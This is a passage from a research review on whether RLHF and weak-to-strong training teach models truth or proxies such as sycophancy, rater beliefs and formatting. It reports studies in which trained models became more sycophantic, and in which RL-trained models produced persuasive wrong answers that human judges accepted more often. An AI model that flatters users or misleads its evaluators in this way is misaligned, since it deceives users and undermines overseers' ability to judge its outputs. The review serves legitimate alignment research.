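On valid claims, truth and agreement favour the same response, so the large gaps in that row are not evidence for either concept. The last row is closer to a set of examples that separate the two. If raters reliably rewarded correction, all three of its numbers would be clearly negative. Only Community Alignment's is negative, and only slightly, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the agreeable response. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a dataset full of valid claims can favour agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded.

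Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which comparisons matter for this. When a user is wrong, only "mixed pairs", which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, can teach a reward model to score one kind above the other. Their statistic is the average over mixed pairs of

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If the standard reward-model formula can represent the raters' preferences exactly, a positive value means that the reward model will score agreement higher on average, and weak optimization against it will make the language model more sycophantic.

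Counting how often the agreeing answer wins can give the wrong result. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the statistic is about −0.09 because the tenth pair outweighs the other nine. A forecaster would also need many ratings of each pair, since a single vote isn't enough to estimate a probability. Shapira and colleagues instead measured the resulting tilt in public reward models. The tilt favoured agreement for roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, and its sign predicted whether selecting high-scoring answers would make sycophancy more or less common.

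They conjecture that raters produce more sycophantic rewards when they judge answers to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a misconception will prefer answers that share it. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture. But people also started their own conversations in Community Alignment, which shows almost no preference for agreement, so having people rate answers to their own prompts doesn't seem to be enough to produce sycophantic rewards. Community Alignment also differs from Chatbot Arena in that its four answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and in 70% of its pairs the two answers were equally agreeable.

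Preference data may also matter less than researchers had assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But the preferred responses did lean towards sycophancy. In all three model families, they scored higher than the rejected ones along an activation direction that the researchers had linked to sycophantic answers.

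These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much of their fine-tuning data came from stronger models that had been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced them indirectly. Even so, a forecaster should measure the model that is about to receive the feedback, which may already tend to agree, as well as the original pre-trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives another reason to do so, deriving that under weak optimization, the change in how often a model agrees is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is how often it agreed beforehand. For the same difference in reward, a model that starts at 95% will move only about a fifth as far as one that starts at 50%.

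### Raters' mistakes can grow during training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

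The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, giving them three minutes per answer and access to the passage. They also hired 10 students to judge the programs, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
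| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, yet people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people ended up less accurate than a coin toss, so labels collected from them at that point would have been evidence against the truth.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems with the training. The reward models never saw the passage, and the language model saw only its opening, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models' information was deliberately limited because human judges in an earlier study had also lacked the full text.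 When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, training with the Chatbot Arena reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other reward model, and they made only small checks of the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

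The human judgments are still good evidence that people accept persuasive wrong answers, since the judges had the passage. But it is uncertain whether ordinary training would produce such answers. A reward model that isn't given the passage can't distinguish true answers from false ones, however salient truth may be in general, and has to rely on proxies such as the quality of the argument. Forecasters should therefore measure extractability on the exact text that the reward model will be given.

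The study also suggests that the error rate in ratings measured before training may not last. Developers often collect new ratings as a model changes, and if the model's wrong answers have become more convincing, the new ratings will contain more errors than the earlier ones.

### The cost of label errors

If raters label answers by what they believe, a model that predicts the rater's beliefs (a human simulator) fits every label, including the mistaken ones that a truthful model would not fit. We can calculate how large this advantage can be with the formula from *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, which adds the length of a rule to the length of the corrections needed for the labels it gets wrong.

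Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels saying whether answers are true, and 50 of them (5%) are wrong because the raters were mistaken. A learner that uses truth to predict the labels can give each prediction a probability of 95%. It then pays for the labels as follows:

- 950 correct labels at −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 bits each: about 70 bits
- 50 wrong labels at −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits each: about 216 bits

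The total is about 286 bits. A learner that uses the raters' beliefs predicts every label with certainty, so it needs no extra bits for the labels. Truth has the shorter total description only if its rule takes at least 286 fewer bits to describe than the rule for the raters' beliefs. This difference in rule length is truth's salience advantage, and it depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

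The saving is fixed, but the number of bits needed for corrections grows with the data. With 10,000 labels of the same kind, coding by truth takes about 2,860 more bits than coding by belief. In the next table, truth starts with an assumed advantage of 1,000 bits, chosen only for illustration.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Extra cost of truth per 1,000 labels | Labels needed to cancel a 1,000-bit advantage |
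|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 bits | 88,000 |
| 1% | 81 bits | 12,400 |
| 5% | 286 bits | 3,500 |
| 10% | 469 bits | 2,100 |

More data of the same kind therefore favours the proxy. An error rate of 5% is realistic, since *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people made mistakes in 5–10% of their labels for a set of simple video games. If each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts supplied one comparison, and 5% of those comparisons were wrong, truth would need an advantage of about 9,500 bits over the proxy.

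This argument applies only to errors that the proxy predicts. In *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (2024), researchers flipped 30% of the training labels at random, and the algorithm still became more accurate than the labels it learned from. No simple rule predicts random errors, so they reduce how well the truth and its proxies match the labels by the same amount. Predictable errors are also harder to notice. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes models that seemed to perform well with up to 25% of their labels wrong, because the validation data contained the same mistakes.

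Real raters make both kinds of error. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong labels are random slips and 20 reflect misconceptions that the raters share. The belief rule now mispredicts the 30 slips, and encoding those exceptions takes about 194 bits, so truth's disadvantage shrinks from 286 bits to 92. It shrinks further if raters disagree and the model can't tell who rated what.

The calculation also assumes a learner that finds the shortest total description. Networks only approximate this. Developers often train for only a few passes through the data, and a model that learns truth early may stop before it has learned to predict the raters' mistakes. (Whether strong models copy a weak supervisor's errors is the subject of the next section.)

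The model might also learn a mixed rule, such as "the truth, except on nutrition, where popular opinion applies". If the raters' mistakes cluster in a few subjects, describing the exceptions could take far fewer than 286 bits. A model that learned this rule would repeat the raters' errors about nutrition and tell the truth about everything else, which would be much better than simulating the raters fully.

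### Removing doubtful labels and correcting them

A developer who could find all 50 wrong labels could either delete them or have an expert relabel them. Deleting them leaves 950 labels that fit both rules perfectly, so neither rule needs corrections and the model's choice depends on salience alone. Relabeling them helps more, because it turns evidence for the proxy into evidence for truth. The belief rule then fails on 50 of the 1,000 labels and needs the 286 bits of corrections.

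In practice, developers would have to delete labels that merely look doubtful. Suppose they drop 200 of the 1,000 labels and catch 45 of the 50 errors. The five errors left among 800 labels would still put truth at a disadvantage of about 44 bits, down from 286 before filtering. That disadvantage still grows with the data, so collecting and filtering eight times as much would raise it to about 350 bits. Filtering can also remove the most useful labels, since a true answer that most people reject looks doubtful too.

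Raters' confidence is a poor guide to which labels to drop. After the model was trained on the question task, Wen and colleagues' judges more often accepted its wrong answers with 100% confidence, so a filter based on confidence would keep those labels.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes an alternative that uses a small set of expert labels. An influence function estimates how each training label changes a reward model's error on other data. Researchers can use the expert's labels as that other data to identify which of a non-expert's labels push the reward model away from the expert's judgment. The method needs an expert who knows the right answers, so it can't help with questions nobody can settle.

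### Proxies that nobody listed

The calculation so far compares truth with only one alternative, the raters' beliefs. A forecaster could correctly predict that truth will beat those beliefs and still be wrong about what the model learns, because the model could learn a third concept that fits the labels just as well as truth and is easier to use. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of labels. Most are too complicated to matter, but a rule that seems strange to people may be simple for a pre-trained model, so people can't list all the rules that matter just by thinking about them.

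Researchers keep finding new candidate proxies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that high-quality reward models still favour known proxies such as length and overconfidence. It also found biases towards particular models' writing styles and biases related to answer order. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds shifts in the rater's state, which are unrelated to whether an answer agrees with the user.

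Several methods now search for candidates automatically. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analyse a dataset in three steps:

1. They turn the two responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active in any one pair.
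2. They show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and ask it what distinguishes the responses. They keep the description only if it also predicts where the feature appears in other pairs.
3. They use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length.

The first two steps show which features vary within pairs. They don't use the raters' choices, so developers can run them before paying for ratings. If the two responses in every pair are equally truthful, rating them won't produce evidence about truth, and developers can generate different responses first.

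Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. For 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, the researchers compared the active features with raters' written reasons, which the method had not used. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

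Some of the features are familiar. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured headings, lists and bold text by 19 percentage points. HH-RLHF's raters penalised uncertain or evasive answers by 14 points, which could teach a model to sound confident even when it doesn't know the answer. Others would be hard to guess. In Community Alignment, raters penalised responses that emphasised environmental sustainability by 34 points. They did not seem to oppose sustainability, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. It was usually irrelevant to the question, but a model trained on these choices might learn to avoid the subject even where it matters.

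Developers can also use a discovered feature to correct labels. Chatbot Arena's voters penalised refusals by 31 points, often choosing unsafe content over a justified refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other subjects. Random guessing would score 25% on the safety test.

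Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. Their method can therefore find features other than truth that predict the ratings, but it cannot show how well truth predicts them. The embeddings also represent the response without the prompt, so the method may miss agreement with the user unless the response repeats what the user believes.

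The features correlate with raters' choices but may not have caused them. This matters less for forecasting what a model will learn than for explaining the raters' behaviour, because a model can learn any feature that predicts the labels.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an earlier method that prompts language models to propose principles behind people's choices. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the votes against refusals, which the earlier method had missed. *UNMASK* (2026) applies another search method to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Formatted headers were a major clue to the preferred answer in the part meant to test factuality, as was an opening that sounded like a teacher's in the mathematics part. A reward model could use such clues to score well without checking any facts.

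*RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a causal test. The system proposes reasons why a reward model scored one response above another, then edits the responses in both directions to see whether the scores change as expected. Researchers keep a reason as a possible bias only if it passes this test and the reward model's ranking of the pair differed from the human raters'. This is better evidence than a correlation in the data. The test requires a trained reward model, but a forecaster could use it to find proxies that earlier reward models learned and add them to the list of candidates for the next one.

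## What does weak-to-strong generalization show about salient concepts?

Strong language models trained on a weaker model's flawed labels usually end up more accurate than the weaker model, so they can learn an intended concept even when a proxy fits the labels better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI reported this result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and suggested that it depends on salience, which loosely means that a concept is already prominent in a pre-trained model and easily picked up in training. Their evidence supports that explanation fairly well for the mistakes small models make, but gives less reassurance about the mistakes people make.

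### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Burns and colleagues wanted to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so they put a small model in the people's place. For each task, they took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small pre-trained model on correct labels, then had this weak supervisor label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pre-trained model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
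3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate how well the student could have done. They call this copy's performance the strong ceiling.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

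In weak-to-strong generalization, the intended concept is the correct answer, and the proxy is whatever the weak supervisor would answer. The two differ only on the supervisor's mistakes, where the labels always match the proxy. A developer is in the same position when raters always mark answers according to their own beliefs.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest. The results varied greatly by task:

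| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Typically about half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | A term that rewards confident predictions (nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size | A chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next |
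| Reward modelling on ChatGPT comparisons | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra fine-tuning on the text of the comparisons (10–20 points more) |

The confidence term in the first row strengthens the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. It raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. None of the remedies worked on every task.

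Reward modelling is the task closest to training on human feedback, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues list why as an open question. One possibility is that the language tasks mostly require a single familiar judgment, such as whether a review is positive, while raters' preferences combine many small considerations.

The "correct" labels in the reward-modelling task were also human raters' choices. A student that recovered the whole performance gap would have learned to predict those choices, including any preference for agreeable answers, and would therefore be a human simulator. The results show how well a strong model can recover human preferences from a weak model's imitation of them, but provide little evidence about whether it can recover the truth from human preferences.

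### Evidence that salience matters

Burns and colleagues looked at salience in three ways. The first was few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model. On seven language tasks, most models did poorly when shown five correctly labelled examples, but the largest models often did about as well as they did after fine-tuning. Evidently, these largest models could already do the tasks and needed only enough information to identify the right one.

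Accuracy fell when the weak supervisor supplied the five labels, but for the largest students it still matched or exceeded the accuracy from plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Five labels can indicate a task but are probably too few to convey a supervisor's pattern of mistakes.

The second test tried to make a concept more salient. Before training a reward model on weak labels, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and all the candidate responses, without showing it which responses people preferred. Recovery rose by 10–20 percentage points. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so the gain doesn't just reflect a better model. When they also stopped training at the best point, which they could identify only by using the correct labels, recovery reached 30–40%.

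Lovering and colleagues had proposed this kind of experiment to test whether extractability affects what a model learns or is only correlated with it. The result suggests that it has an effect, but the test was indirect, because Burns and colleagues did not report how salient the raters' preferences were before and after the extra training. Some of the responses may also have come from people or stronger models, which would have given the student information that its supervisor lacked. Training on thousands of chatbot responses could also make length, formatting and flattery more salient, as well as quality. A developer who used this method to make truth more salient would need to check that it did not increase the salience of the proxies more.

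The third test used linear probes on the final layer of activations. The table shows average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pre-trained model, using correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, followed by a probe using correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, closing 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. The probe in the second row was also noticeably more accurate than the students' answers after plain fine-tuning on weak labels. The student's activations contained information about the right answers that it was not using, much as Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models contained a shortcut they had largely stopped following.

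A probe applied before training understates what the model can learn from training. A forecaster who treated 72% as the limit for these models would have been ten points too low. The probe might still rank tasks correctly, as Mehri and Schütze's did for relations between facts, if training raises accuracy by roughly the same amount on each. But a forecast about feedback has to compare two concepts on the same data. If training raised the probe's accuracy by 6 points for truth and 15 points for a proxy, a comparison made before training could rank truth first even though the proxy ends up ahead.

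Measuring description length by fine-tuning the whole model, as Lovering and colleagues did, should miss less, though it takes more compute. Burns and colleagues did not settle on a measure of salience, and their paper lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its open questions. They used salience to interpret their results, not to predict on which of the 22 datasets weak-to-strong generalization would work well.

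### When students copy their supervisor's mistakes

Strong students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, and copied more the longer they trained. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the correct labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and on reward modelling it recovered about 5 points more.

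Developers without an answer key can't use this method. They can stop when the student best matches held-out weak labels, but on language tasks the student then performed 10 points worse than at the best stopping point. A student may also follow the intended concept early in training and the proxy later, so a forecast has to specify how long training will last.

Another sign of copying is how often the student and supervisor agree. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of test examples and the student agrees with it on 85%. Even if the student agrees on every example the supervisor got right, it must also repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of examples, which is half of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after plain fine-tuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three kinds of task. The confidence term reduced agreement,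 mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. In a few cases, students trained with it matched the correct answers more often than the supervisor's labels.

Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. One explanation is that a small model's mistakes come from its own crude heuristics, and a large model doesn't already have a concept that matches them.

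To test this, the researchers constructed labels whose errors were easy or hard to copy. In one set of experiments, they used linear classifiers on a model's activations for science questions. The student could use all the numbers in those activations, but some supervisors could use only a subset. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment on the original language tasks.

| Source of the errors in the labels | How easily the student could copy them | Result |
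|---|---|---|
| A supervisor limited to a subset of the student's information | Easily | The student did little better than the supervisor |
| Random changes to correct labels | Not at all | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
| A limited supervisor's mistakes, plus random changes | Partly | The student did about as well as the limited supervisor |
| An ordinary weak supervisor, with its verdict added to the prompt | Trivially | Students recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% ordinarily |

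The third row matches the earlier calculation for raters who make both random slips and shared mistakes. The student filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. It had learned the limited supervisor's concept, but a developer who saw that it was more accurate than its labels might have concluded that it had learned the truth.

In the last experiment, the researchers added to every prompt a sentence in which the speaker gave the weak supervisor's verdict and asked what the model thought. The training labels and the pre-trained model stayed the same, and the correct answer was presumably no harder to work out. But with the proxy written in the prompt, the student lost nearly all of its advantage over its supervisor. Even with the confidence term, it recovered only about 5% of the gap, compared with about 80% ordinarily. This is good evidence that what a student learns depends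 on how salient the intended concept is relative to the proxy, not just on how salient it is by itself. The student's behavior also resembles sycophancy, because it learned to repeat an opinion stated in the prompt.

The researchers also altered correct labels at a fixed error rate, choosing them at random or from the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the examples on which the ceiling model was most or least sure. The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. A rater's overall error rate is therefore a poor basis for a forecast unless the forecaster also knows what kind of errors the rater makes.

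### Would a strong model copy human mistakes?

The optimistic interpretation of these results is that a model learns the concepts in pre-training, and the labels only have to indicate which one to use. A model that can write complicated code probably has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so a supervisor who often misjudges code could still train the model to use that representation. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. If that trend continued, more capable models would be more likely to learn the intended concept rather than a human simulator.

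Burns and colleagues give two reasons for doubt, the first of which they call "imitation saliency". Their student models were never pre-trained to imitate small language models, but pre-training does teach language models to predict what people write, including their misconceptions. A future model may therefore easily predict what a rater would say. Its situation would then be more like the experiment with the verdict in the prompt than like the ordinary experiments.

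The other reason is pre-training leakage. People had probably discussed questions similar to those in the language datasets online, with correct answers, so the student models may have seen the intended concept used many times. Knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to bring out.

The researchers tested the second concern on a small scale with image models. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise two classifiers, each built on a model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, and the classifiers it supervised reached 60.7% and 64.2%, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap. Salience therefore doesn't require that a model has seen the labels before. But there was no more reason to expect these image models to imitate AlexNet than to expect GPT-4 to imitate a small language model, so the experiment doesn't address the first concern.

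For truthfulness, the first concern is more serious. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors when those errors were foreign to the student, but human errors are not foreign to it. On *TruthfulQA*, larger models generally repeated more human errors. The hopeful reading is more plausible for raters' errors that follow no familiar pattern, such as errors from tiredness or misreading a long answer. Burns and colleagues suggested testing how much the difference between small models' errors and human errors matters by having third-graders, instead of a small model, supervise a strong model.

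Developers who collect labels only where raters are reliable face a related problem, because training on easy examples may not improve a model's performance on hard ones. In chess, models trained on correct moves for easy puzzles did no better on puzzles rated above 2,000, a level that few players reach, than they had without the training. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well. How well training on questions that people can settle carries over to questions they can't may therefore depend heavily on the subject.

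### Does the result hold for openly available models?

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, including the original 22. Every model was almost perfect on four of them, leaving nothing to recover. The student did better than its supervisor on all of the other 21. The basic effect therefore also occurs outside OpenAI's models.

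The group interprets salience as a statistical prior, a tendency to favour some hypotheses before seeing data. The labels give stronger evidence for the weak model's heuristics than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth. This is the same trade-off as that between the length of a rule and the amount of correction its predictions need.

If that is right, methods that make the student rely more on its prior should help, and EleutherAI tried several. In one, trained students relabeled their own training data, and fresh copies were trained on the new labels. In others, EleutherAI fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's activations and used them to make predictions, to replace the weak labels, or to remove the 10% of labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. None of these methods consistently improved on plain training, and the classifiers often did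 much worse. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement could easily have been chance.

These failures are weak evidence against treating salience as whatever a simple classifier can find in the activations. They are also consistent with the group's suggestion that plain training had already brought out nearly everything the model knew about these tasks. A more worrying possibility is that a method that relies on salience will find a salient concept unrelated to the task. The group expected this to happen if relabelling was repeated enough times, and concluded that developers still need a trusted set of answers to check whether a model has generalized as they hoped. The replication confirmed the effect but did not provide a way to predict its size on a new dataset.

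### Theories that explain the effect afterwards

Many theories now explain how a student can outperform its teacher, and some don't involve salience. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a student and a teacher that fit the same class of linear models. The student is trained on a limited number of examples labelled by the teacher, which give it too little information to reproduce the teacher exactly. This limitation alone can make the student more accurate than the teacher. A student that outperforms its teacher may therefore not have started with a more salient concept of the truth. A forecaster who attributed such a gain to salience would expect it to persist as the dataset grew, and could be wrong.

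Another group of theories begins with mistakes that the student can't fit. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an early version in its survey of previous work, along with a parallel line of work that relates the student's gain to its misfit, meaning how far its predictions differ from the teacher's. Xu, Yao and colleagues extended those results to a wider range of models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025). Researchers can measure misfit without correct labels, but only after training the student. It can therefore help a developer assess a finished model but can't replace the training run.

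*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) presents one of two theories that deal directly with latent knowledge. It analyses a small neural network that starts with rough information about where a feature lies among its possible inputs. Awano and Suzuki prove that training on a weak model's outputs can bring the network close to the feature, though the weak model's errors limit how close. The number of examples required depends on the size of the region the network has to search, which may be far smaller than the full space of inputs. This explains precisely how flawed labels could elicit something a model partly knows. But the proof assumes that the network has this partial knowledge and that the weak model already closely approximates the right feature. A forecaster would still have to find out whether those conditions hold.

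Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, also treat the problem as transferring a latent concept to a strong model. They prove that plain fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits, and that a procedure that refines the labels can overcome them. For a forecaster, this implies that the same model and supervisor can produce different outcomes under different training methods.

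### Measurements that could be made in advance

Some recent work uses quantities that a developer could know before training the student. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data in which most examples fit a misleading pattern. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a cow in a desert is a separating example for the animal and its background. Their theory depends on the share of such atypical examples in the teacher's training data and the share in the data that the teacher labels for the student.

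If the shares are equal, the student will outperform its teacher given enough labels. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Experiments with image benchmarks supported the theory. It allows a forecast only if someone can recognise the atypical examples and count them. It also suggests a possible drawback to collecting more separating examples. If raters formed their judgment on ordinary questions and then label a set full of popular misconceptions, a strong model may outperform them by less than it would on ordinary questions.

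Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found a similar weakness in tests on images, text and preferences. When the kind of data changed, plain training often left the student less accurate than its supervisors. Someone forecasting from familiar data may therefore wrongly expect the student to outperform its supervisors on unfamiliar data.

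Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closer to a general forecasting method. They compare the weak and strong models' activations on the same texts to estimate how much the strong model can represent that the weak model can't. According to their theory, the weak model makes mistakes about whatever its main representations leave out, and the strong model learns those mistakes only if its own main representations can express them. A higher estimate therefore predicts that the strong model will perform worse after learning from the weak one.

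The theory also shows that a student can fit its training labels almost perfectly without repeating the supervisor's mistakes on new examples. In one mathematical example, the supervisor's error is 0.4. A student that fits the supervisor's training labels almost exactly has an error of only 0.16 on new examples, because it has memorised the mistakes using details that don't recur.

Calculating the overlap requires no task labels. Xue and colleagues tested the overlap as a predictor on eight datasets, using 150 small transformers and 52 larger language models. In one experiment, 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B, and the overlap correlated strongly with the student's error, even among supervisors whose size predicted that error poorly. The researchers could have calculated the overlap from the pre-trained models before fine-tuning the student.

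But each experiment held the strong model fixed and compared supervisors, so the results are more useful to someone choosing a supervisor than to someone with only one set of raters. A more basic limitation is that the measure doesn't use the labels, so it has the same value whichever concept the developer wants to teach. It could help predict which of two supervisors will produce a better student, but not whether the student will learn truth or agreement. The full formula in the theory does include the correct labels, so a version calculated from some expert answers might help predict which concept the student will learn.

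Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the strong model instead. They took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pre-training, and trained each on preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness labelled by a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. The earliest versions did not outperform the smaller model, but later ones did, and the improvement eventually levelled off.

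The researchers then compared the students' accuracy with two measurements of the pre-trained versions: the accuracy of a linear probe for the preferred response, and ordinary evaluation loss. The table shows how much of the variation in the students' accuracy each measurement accounted for.

| Model and preference data | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 90% | 26% |
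| Pythia, helpfulness | 66% | 37% |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 56% | 35% |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 44% | 45% |

The probe did better in three of the four cases, so the results depend on more than general progress in pre-training. Yao and colleagues suggest that such measurements could be used to estimate success before an expensive training run. They have not yet done this, since they calculated the correlations after training all the students. The probe correlations also cover the first 50 versions, when both the probe and the student improve from a low starting point, and the correlations may be weaker among fully trained models. The students were linear classifiers on fixed activations, so it is less surprising that the probe, also a linear classifier, predicted their accuracy. As in the original reward-modelling experiment, the intended concept was what people prefer.

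Forecasting without correct answers also has limits. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a broad class of linear students that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine its value as a teacher, because the student filters out some errors and inherits others. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

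They then construct two worlds in which the texts, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the correct labels differ. The student trained on the first supervisor's labels is more accurate than that supervisor in one world and less accurate in the other. No method that uses only the models and the weak labels can distinguish the two worlds, however much unlabelled data it has. Xue and colleagues' measure can still be useful on average, because real tasks are not chosen to defeat it.

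Li and Cai show, though, that a limited number of correct labels can supply the missing information. The number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. Li and Cai's proofs don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, but they support EleutherAI's request for trusted answers, which are also needed to measure description length.

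## What do reward-model tests show about which concept wins?

When training data fits several concepts equally well, reward models tend to learn one that favours text resembling what people write online. Trial runs on smaller models have been better than a measurement taken before training at predicting what a larger model will learn. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) report both findings in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, for which they assembled 69 pairs of training and test sets. The intended concept throughout is following the user's instruction. Most of these tests have a clear right answer, unlike the reward-model experiments of Burns and colleagues, where the target was whatever raters preferred.

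The researchers were interested in instructions too difficult for people to evaluate, so they used tests that people can grade as analogies. For example, a training method that generalizes from easy mathematics to hard mathematics is more likely to generalize to problems that no person can check.

### Large shifts and targeted shifts

Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with up to 30 billion parameters to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. They then tested each model on a different kind of data, often one very unlike the training data. After training on Python problems, the 30B model chose the right answer to 84% of questions about US history. Models trained on easy versions of a task often did well on hard versions too.

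A model could have passed these tests either by recognising instruction-following or by preferring competent-looking writing, because a response that fails to follow an instruction usually looks worse in other ways too. The researchers therefore built a second group of tests to separate instruction-following from particular proxies. In one, the better response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test.

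One targeted test offers the responder a reward for disobeying. In a simplified example, the user asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, even though using them would earn the responder $100. The response "dog" follows the instruction, but a person might well write "DOG" to get the money, so a reward model that has learned what people plausibly write could prefer "DOG". On ordinary instructions, the response that follows the instruction is usually also the one a person would plausibly write.

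To score such a test, the researchers compare the model's accuracy with what it could have achieved:

elicitation = S / T,

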